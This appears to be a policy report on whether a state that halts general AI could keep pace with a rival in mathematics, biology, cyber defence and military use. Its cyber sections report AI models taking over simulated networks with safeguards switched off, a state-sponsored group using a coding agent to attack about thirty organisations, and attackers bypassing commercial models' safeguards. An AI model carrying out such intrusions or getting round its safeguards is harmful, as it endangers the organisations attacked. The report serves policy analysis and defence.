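In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from the proofs that passed. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

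A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the new problems. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving famous research problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had settled a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

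∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (resistance to flow), and f is any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u lets a flow intensify itself, while νΔu smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could intensify until its speed became infinite. OpenAI proved that it can, under a smooth outside force, and published a version of the proof in Lean.

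TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. A single agent would have to work continuously for a century to put in as much time. A rival could work this fast only if it had enough chips to run thousands of agents at once.

The credit is in dispute. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, two of those researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced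 Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

The November proof is encouraging for people who use AI as a tool, because the unforced result is stronger than the one OpenAI's agents found. It is less encouraging for a state that has halted general AI, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had the AI of late 2026, and mathematicians limited to 2023 models would have had nothing comparable.

In October 2026, AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but their running time still grew as cⁿ for some c greater than 1. The hypothesis held that no method could avoid this kind of growth. The new algorithms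 take 2^o(n) steps, which is fewer than cⁿ on large enough problems, for any c greater than 1.

OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October with a proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. Two companies' models solved the problem in the same month, so they probably weren't just lucky.

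Neither discovery gives its owner an obvious weapon. Engineers can go on simulating air and water as before, and an algorithm that scales better on enormous problems may not be faster on problems of practical size. But the ability to make such discoveries could also produce an algorithm with immediate uses, including in encryption.

As in finance, the general models probably used far more computation than the specialists, so nobody knows how well a specialised prover would do with equal resources. AlphaProof was also limited by design, because it needed someone to state the theorem. A researcher has to decide which intermediate results to try for, borrow methods from other fields and notice when an approach is failing, and breadth probably helps with all three.

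Anthropic observes that most recent discoveries made with AI have come from fields such as mathematics, where results can be checked quickly. A rival would probably gain its largest lead in those fields.

### What 950 agents found in viral DNA

Results in biology take longer to check, and Anthropic's most publicised result in the field is still unfinished. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from scientists. The task was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

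*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions without human input. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to the company's scientists.

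One Claude agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern belongs to a system with three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene, and between 3 and 21 copies of a sequence about 200 letters long. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic believes Claude was the first to notice the other two parts. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target.

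Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why a general agent might find something a narrow program would miss. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it overlooks oddities they did not expect. A human expert can notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

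Nobody yet knows what the system does. Fifteen minutes into infection, short pieces of RNA produced from the repeats make up up to 8 per cent of the virus's RNA, so they presumably have some function. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those pieces, and there is no evidence that the system edits genes. Some biologists object to calling this a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026) cites a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

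Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research had already described the same pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations. But he suspects people guided the search more than the company implied. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people behind the study are senior molecular biologists.

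Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre publishes. If he is right, a researcher using Claude as an assistant had found what the agents found, and biologists in a halting state could presumably do the same with a model from before the halt. The agents would still have been much faster, because they surveyed the whole database in less than a day. A rival could repeat that survey for hundreds of enzyme families, though its scientists would then have to work out what each find did.

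### General agents can use narrow tools

Comparing AlphaFold with a general agent would be misleading, because the agent can run AlphaFold. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company has a different aim from the AlphaFold project and wants AI to work with teams throughout the scientific process.

General models can use narrow scientific tools, as they did in Anthropic's protein experiment. The company asked its Claude models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to design binders, small proteins that attach firmly to a target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in this way. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the available tools included RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN. RFdiffusion proposes a shape that should fit the target, ProteinMPNN suggests amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks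 the result. The Claude models chose where on the target to aim, decided which programs to run, and revised the designs over several rounds.

Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, and Claude succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets.

| Designer | Share of designs that worked |
|---|---|
| Typical current projects | 10–15% |
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 22.6% |
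| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |

The comparison with typical projects is rough, because those had different targets and budgets, and researchers had already studied most of Claude's targets closely. But Claude also matched or beat the top entrants on the targets for which Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, had held open competitions. Against a protein called RBX1, for example, 40 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of the entries. Claude did in two days what can take a specialist weeks. For the session covering all the targets, each model could use up to 12,500 hours of chip time, or about 260 chips running for 48 hours. That is a small amount for a state, even one with few chips.

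General agents often need narrow tools to be reliable. In another test that Anthropic describes, general agents could not retrieve virus sequences from a public database accurately enough to build a dependable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent once researchers gave them a simple retrieval program. *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also judges general agents insufficient for complex projects in protein science and proposes a more specialised system of agents.

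A rival would therefore have both general agents and narrow tools. If a halting state published a better structure predictor, the rival's agents could use it the next day. To gain an advantage from its narrow tools, the halting state would have to keep them secret or build ones the rival could not easily copy.

The protein results are also partly encouraging for a halting state, because a better general model may add little once specialised programs do most of the design. Opus 4.8 came within about four percentage points of the more capable Mythos Preview when both worked on all the targets at once. It also designed several binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed. A state that halted in late 2026 would keep models of this quality and could let them run such projects, if the terms of the halt allowed it.

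That advantage might not last in every field. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, an agent that combines a general language model with a library of biological tools. Its developers can improve its reasoning by switching to a stronger language model, which a state that had halted general AI would not have.

### Laboratories, trials and factories

Proteins designed on a computer must still be tested in a laboratory, which took weeks for Claude's designs, and a protein that binds well is far from being a drug. Suppose a specialist needs four weeks to design a set of proteins and a laboratory needs another four to test them. An agent that does the design in two days cuts the total from 56 days to 30, which makes the whole project a little less than twice as fast.

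Anthropic's chemistry experiment had a similar result on a smaller scale. Claude took 23 minutes to analyse one set of measurements and 19 minutes to analyse another, working on both at once, and it matched a commercial laboratory's estimate of a sample's purity. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The laboratory spent only about two minutes on hands-on processing for each measurement of the first kind, according to its records. Most of the four days must have gone on other work and waiting, and the laboratory could reduce both without a better general model.

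Human trials slow research even more. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences work, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI could not speed up clinical trials. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), the company now wants to make all life-sciences research and development ten times faster. If a drug takes twelve years and trials account for six of them, making everything else ten times faster still leaves 6.6 years. Anthropic could reach its goal only if trials became much shorter too, which would depend largely on regulators.

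Past progress in biology is also a reason for caution. OpenAI notes in a paper on biomedical research that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen roughly ten-millionfold, from about $3 billion to a few hundred dollars. Developing a new drug did not become cheaper over the same decades, because the other steps in the process still limited progress.

Agents could still save laboratory time by choosing better experiments. To get ten successes, a laboratory has to test about 29 designs if 35 per cent of them work, but 80 if only 12.5 per cent do. A halting state could respond by automating its laboratories. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes a system in which machine learning and language models propose changes to an enzyme, and robots make and test the new versions. The system needs only a starting sequence and a way to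 measure success. It could work well with permitted AI, because each round of tests provides new data on the problem being solved.

Manufacturing limits both sides in much the same way. A new alloy or battery has no military or economic effect until someone builds a factory to produce it, and a halting state with more factories could use a discovery before the rival that found it. Software and mathematics have no such delay, so a rival could exploit a new algorithm within hours.

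### Published and secret discoveries

Scientists in a halting state could read whatever the rival published. Suppose the rival makes ten discoveries for each one the halting state makes and publishes eight of them. If the halting state publishes everything, the rival can use eleven discoveries and the halting state nine. If the rival publishes nothing, the halting state can use only its own.

More generally, if the rival makes r discoveries for each one by the halting state and publishes a share p of them, then

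rival's usable discoveries ÷ halting state's usable discoveries = (r + 1)/(pr + 1)

This ratio never exceeds 1/p, however large r becomes. A rival that publishes 80 per cent of its discoveries can have at most 1.25 times as many to use as the state that halted, even if the rival's research is a thousand times faster. The calculation ignores publication delays and treats all discoveries as equally valuable, though a rival would presumably keep the most useful ones secret.

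Companies currently publish a great deal because they want publicity and customers. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in full, and Anthropic shared the prompts, protein models and laboratory data from its binder experiment. Computer scientists everywhere could read the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and simplify it. But a government that saw itself in a contest with the halting states might stop companies from publishing.

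The discoveries are much easier to get than the AI that made them. OpenAI did not release the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In August 2026, Anthropic was blocking the use of its most capable model for life-science research, partly because the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. A halting state might be able to read about a new enzyme but not use the system that found it.

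The country that makes a discovery may not be the first to use it. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how radio waves scatter from the edges of objects. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects division, recounts in *Skunk Works* (1994) how one of his engineers found the theory in translation and used it to calculate how an aircraft would appear on radar. The United States then built the first stealth aircraft. A halting state could likewise use its rival's science if it kept enough skilled scientists and engineers to recognise what was useful.

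## Could narrow tools defend networks against general AI attackers?

A rival can exploit a flaw in another country's software the day it finds it, so a halting state could fall behind faster in cyber defence than in most other fields. The halting state could probably protect a well-run network for a while with the AI it still permits, but it would rely more on general models built before the halt than on narrow systems. For lasting protection, it would need software with fewer flaws.

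### Finding, repairing and installing

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix that removes it without breaking anything else, and install the fix on every machine that runs the program.

Defenders have some advantages in finding and repairing flaws. A program's maker has its source code, the version people can read, while attackers often have only the version that machines run. The maker also knows what the program should do and can search it for flaws before release. A single repair removes the flaw for every customer who installs it. With open-source software, attackers can read the code too, but they can't change the official version.

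Slow installation wastes much of this advantage. A hospital may be unable to restart its equipment, or may first have to check that the repair doesn't break something else. Attackers can also learn from a published repair roughly where the flaw was. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a repair was released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Large-scale attacks typically began within about five days. If an AI already writes a repair in 45 minutes, which is less than a thousandth of that 55-day delay, making it faster would hardly help.

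The number of machines matters too. If a network has 1,000 machines and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being up to date, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one is not. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the political scientist Rebecca Slayton considers it too simple to conclude, as people often do, that cyberspace favours attackers because they need only one way in. In her view, the balance depends on what each side's organisation can do and at what cost.

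An intruder who gets into a network usually has many more steps to take, any of which might raise an alarm. If an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the defenders have an 81 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If better agents cut the risk to 1 per cent per step, the defenders' chance falls to about 28 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much less useful a good alarm system could become as agents improve.

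### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of purpose-built defensive systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each finalist's system worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

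The organisers took real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them, most modelled on past mistakes. A team earned up to two points for proving that a flaw was real and up to six for a working repair. It could earn up to seven more for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose as many for linking them wrongly. Late answers earned half as much as immediate ones. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues' examples fit a penalty of (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's answers that were right, so a team that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent of its points.

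Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in C, an older language used for much essential software. They repaired 11 of the Java flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists no repairs for the six in C.

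The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, but that counts every proof, repair and report, even when several teams did the same work. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they repaired, including both planted and real ones.

| Team | Points for finding flaws | Points for repairs | Final score |
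|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The final scores also include points for linking findings and for judging security alerts, minus penalties. They are a poor measure of skill because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between them to system failures. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems.

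The points for finding flaws are more informative. 42-b3yond-6ug came second there with mostly conventional methods, chiefly fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. It used language models only for supporting jobs. Narrow tools that no halt would touch can therefore find many flaws. (A fault in how the team submitted its work cost it most of its repair points.)

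All seven teams built their systems for one purpose but relied on general language models to write repairs. Trail of Bits came second overall with mid-range models, by dividing the work into small, well-defined steps. A state that had halted general AI could keep improving a system like that without changing the model inside it. The finalists' designs also remained useful outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found another 83 flaws by March 2026, in a follow-up that paid them to search important open-source software.

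### General models as attackers

The teams in DARPA's final did not face an attacker with a better model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well general models attack, including on a simulated company network with weak defences. Taking over the whole network involves 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

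| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

The last two rows come from a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The simulated network had no security staff, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

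AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models found their own way in and took over the network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

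These results overstate the danger from the public versions, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and again no security team was watching. But a rival government could switch off the safeguards on its own companies' models, and at $50 an attempt, it could make 20,000 attempts for $1 million.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol should worry a state that halts general AI most. If the state had stopped at that model, it could have tested its network many times, found no way in, and still lost the network to a slightly newer model. A state that kept GPT-6.2 Astra could attack its own networks first, for the same $50, and close the routes it found.

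That precaution would become less reliable as the rival's AI improved. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two newer models exceeded that trend. After a three-year halt, the rival's AI could complete tasks about 23 times as long at the slower rate, or about 200 times as long at the faster one.

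Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski say the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's findings because it invented some of them.

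### A head start for defenders

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected defenders early access to the model so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar capabilities.

The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months previously. If defenders halved the number of unrepaired machines every 55 days, about a fifth would still be exposed after four months and about 7 per cent after seven. The head start would help most organisations but leave the slowest exposed.

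A halting state would at first have this kind of head start over criminals if its pre-halt models were better than any they could download. The lead might last only four to seven months if developers outside the halt kept releasing open models at the same pace. The state would have no such lead over a rival government that already had models as good, and that government could keep the flaws it found secret.

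### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

The Chinese company Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a rival's promise not to train its models for cyberattacks would not help much. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

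| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The full version gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor and the released version gained 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement came without the material Moonshot removed. Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it trained Kimi K3 further on hundreds of kinds of task and saw gains in all of them. Much of the hacking skill probably transferred from better coding and persistence.

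The released model, though, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the experiment does not show how a model that had never seen such material would perform. The filter may also have missed some of it.

A rival that improved its general models for commercial reasons would probably also make them better at cyberattacks, even without intending to. A halting state could not repeat that broad training, so it would do better to build its specialised cyber-defence model from the strongest model it had before the halt.

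### What stopped the attacks of 2026

So far, attackers have mostly exploited old weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of them used a new kind of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Good practice means installing software patches promptly, protecting passwords, limiting what each account can do and keeping records of activity, none of which requires advanced AI.

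This is the best evidence that a halting state could defend itself with what it has, but the attackers mostly used cheap open models or better ones through resold access. One week later, AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, ordinary criminals could have something as capable between about January and April 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC responded to the results by advising organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install security patches within hours.

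Installing repairs within hours would be hard because there are so many. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Finding flaws faster could harm a defender who can't install the repairs, because each repair draws attention to the flaw it fixes.

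Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, in a piece covered by Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. A state that required human approval for every defensive step would make fewer such mistakes but respond more slowly. It could instead let narrow systems take a few reversible steps on their own, such as isolating a suspicious machine, and leave the rest to people. That might be fast enough for an attack lasting five hours, but not five minutes.

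With good security practices, a state that halted general AI could probably continue to stop most criminals for a year or two. It would have less time against a rival's intelligence agency, which could use the rival's best models against a few important targets.

### States without frontier models of their own

Many states already defend themselves without building frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that these states need permission from the United States or China to use such models, and that this permission can be withdrawn within days. On 12 June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

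Attackers were less affected, because they could still use open models or bypass the safeguards on commercial ones. A state can therefore lose access to the best AI for defence while its enemies keep something nearly as good for attack.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states keep copies of open models and enough computing power to run them, which would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Older models can sort security records, review code and decide which repairs are most urgent, but they call this capability "a floor, not parity". In a joint assessment that tested models on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 on average.

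Unlike the states Woodward and Rogoyski describe, a halting state would have pre-halt models that nobody abroad could switch off. But those states can replace an old model when a better open one appears. If a halt forbade its members to use new general models from abroad, their baseline defenses would stay the same while attackers improved. Members that had never built a frontier model would need the others to share theirs before the halt began, because a coalition's networks are connected and an attacker could enter through the weakest.

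### Software with fewer flaws

Removing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whereas detection has to keep improving as attackers do. Two methods remove whole classes of flaws at once, and no proposed halt would forbid either.

The easier method is to use safer programming languages. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes automatically. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, reports that memory mistakes fell from 76 per cent of flaws in Google's Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most old code alone.

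That worked because flaws are concentrated in new code, while people gradually find and repair the flaws in old code. AI could weaken this advantage by finding old flaws that people missed, as the NCSC fears. A halting state might then have to rewrite old code too. It would still have its pre-halt models, including agents that could write a C compiler in early 2026, and these could probably do much of the translation. People would still have to check that the new program did everything the old one did, including things nobody had written down. Rewriting a country's essential software would probably take a decade or more. The protection against memory mistakes would then last as long as the software did, but a safer language doesn't prevent attacks that use a stolen password or a badly designed login page.

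Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. Aguirre wants a state programme to rewrite existing software to this standard. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. Klein and colleagues report in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

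DARPA later tested software built around such methods on drones and an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers had six weeks and the source code for a small drone but failed to take control of it. On the helicopter, they started with control of one part of the computer and could not break into the rest.

Formally verifying software may be the best use of permitted AI in cyber defence. Proving code correct used to take too much work for most software, but a halting state could use models built before the halt to write proofs in Lean, and so verify far more code than people could alone. A small, reliable program checks each proof, so the AI that wrote it need not be trustworthy or up to date.

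A valid proof does not weaken as attackers become more intelligent, so verified software could resist attack for decades. Attackers would have to look for something the proof did not cover. The specification may describe the wrong behaviour, or the proof may rest on a false assumption, such as that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets even when the software running on them was correct. Attackers can also deceive or bribe people. Verification therefore suits small and critical parts, such as the controls of a power station or the gateway between two networks, better than an entire office system.

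### Secrets and encryption

Encryption protects data even if an attacker intercepts it, but it usually relies on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. AI's progress in mathematics makes it less certain that these problems will stay too hard.

RSA, an older method still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number n = p × q, where p and q are large secret primes. The public key includes n, and anyone who can recover p and q from it can read the messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, in which n has about 309 digits. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring many such keys together.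 Experts had long advised people to use longer keys, so the result mainly threatens old equipment that nobody has updated.

Governments are already replacing RSA because a large quantum computer could break it at any practical key size. Most of the replacements rely on lattice problems. A typical one starts from

b = As + e (mod q)

where A is a public grid of numbers, b is also public, s is the secret and e is a set of small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal s, but with them the best known methods take an impractical amount of time. Many practical schemes build A from a repeating pattern to keep the keys short, which also gives attackers a structure to exploit.

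On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal Claude model. The main paper gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured problems. Quasi-polynomial time might grow like n^(log n), which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. These figures illustrate growth rates and are not estimates of how many steps this attack would take. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

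A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep switching to the new methods. The US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

The same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A state that had halted general AI could respond to a published attack by changing its encryption. If the rival kept an attack secret, the state might keep trusting a broken system for years, and its older models might be unable to find the same weakness.

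Changing the encryption also cannot protect messages that the rival has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca gives a simple test in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2018). Suppose information must stay secret for x years, switching to safer encryption takes y years, and someone will be able to break the old system in z years. Some secrets will be exposed if

x + y > z

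If a state's secrets must stay safe for 25 years and switching to new encryption takes seven, the old encryption has to hold for 32 years. Nobody can promise that when the attackers include rapidly improving AI, and a halting state would know even less than its rival about how long the old encryption is likely to last. It should therefore start switching before the halt and avoid storing or sending secrets it does not need.

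The state could also encrypt important data with two unrelated methods, so that the rival would have to break both. For a few messages, such as orders to nuclear forces, it could use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length. The sender and recipient receive the key in advance and never reuse it. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that a message encrypted this way reveals nothing about the original except its length, however much intelligence or computing power the attacker has. The keys are hard to deliver, because couriers would have to carry key material as long as all the messages combined.

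## How much military strength depends on general AI?

Secure software would keep a rival's hackers out of a country's networks but would not stop missiles or tanks. Most of the AI now used to recognise, track and hit targets is narrow, and a state that halted general AI could keep improving it. General models matter more in headquarters, where staff use them to sift intelligence and draft plans, and in research that might lead to new weapons.

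### What armed forces use now

| Task | Examples | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Software that finds vehicles in drone video | Narrow |
| Guidance | Drones that steer themselves into a target | Narrow |
| Targeting | Israel's Lavender, the American Maven Smart System | Narrow at first, with general models added to Maven |
| Planning | Language models that draft options for commanders | Increasingly general |
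| Logistics | Transport schedulers, language models that plan routes and staff rotas | Both |
| Command | Officers who make the decisions with AI advice | General, but only as an adviser |
| Weapons design | Engineering simulations, general models that help researchers | Both |

Narrow AI has a long military history. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces it back to DART, an American program for planning transport. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that in the Gulf crisis of 1991, DART scheduled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. The program took hours to produce plans that would previously have taken weeks.

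*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists 26 military AI systems that were public by 2024. Armed forces had deployed 14 of them, mostly drones, ground robots and targeting systems. The American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, both built on Meta's Llama language model, had reached only the demonstration stage. General models have since spread through armed forces, but weapons still run mostly on narrow AI.

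### The record of narrow systems

The best evidence that narrow AI guidance works comes from Ukraine. A pilot normally flies an attack drone by radio, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone arrives. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

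At the middle of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. The estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and hit rates will vary with weather, jamming and the target. Still, the estimated improvement is large, and it didn't require a general model.

Training an image-recognition network doesn't take much computation. A small one might use 10 billion calculations (FLOP) to process a picture and three times as many to train on it. Training it on ten million pictures would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the level at which inspections begin under the MIRI draft. A halting state could retrain such a network every week to keep up with new camouflage.

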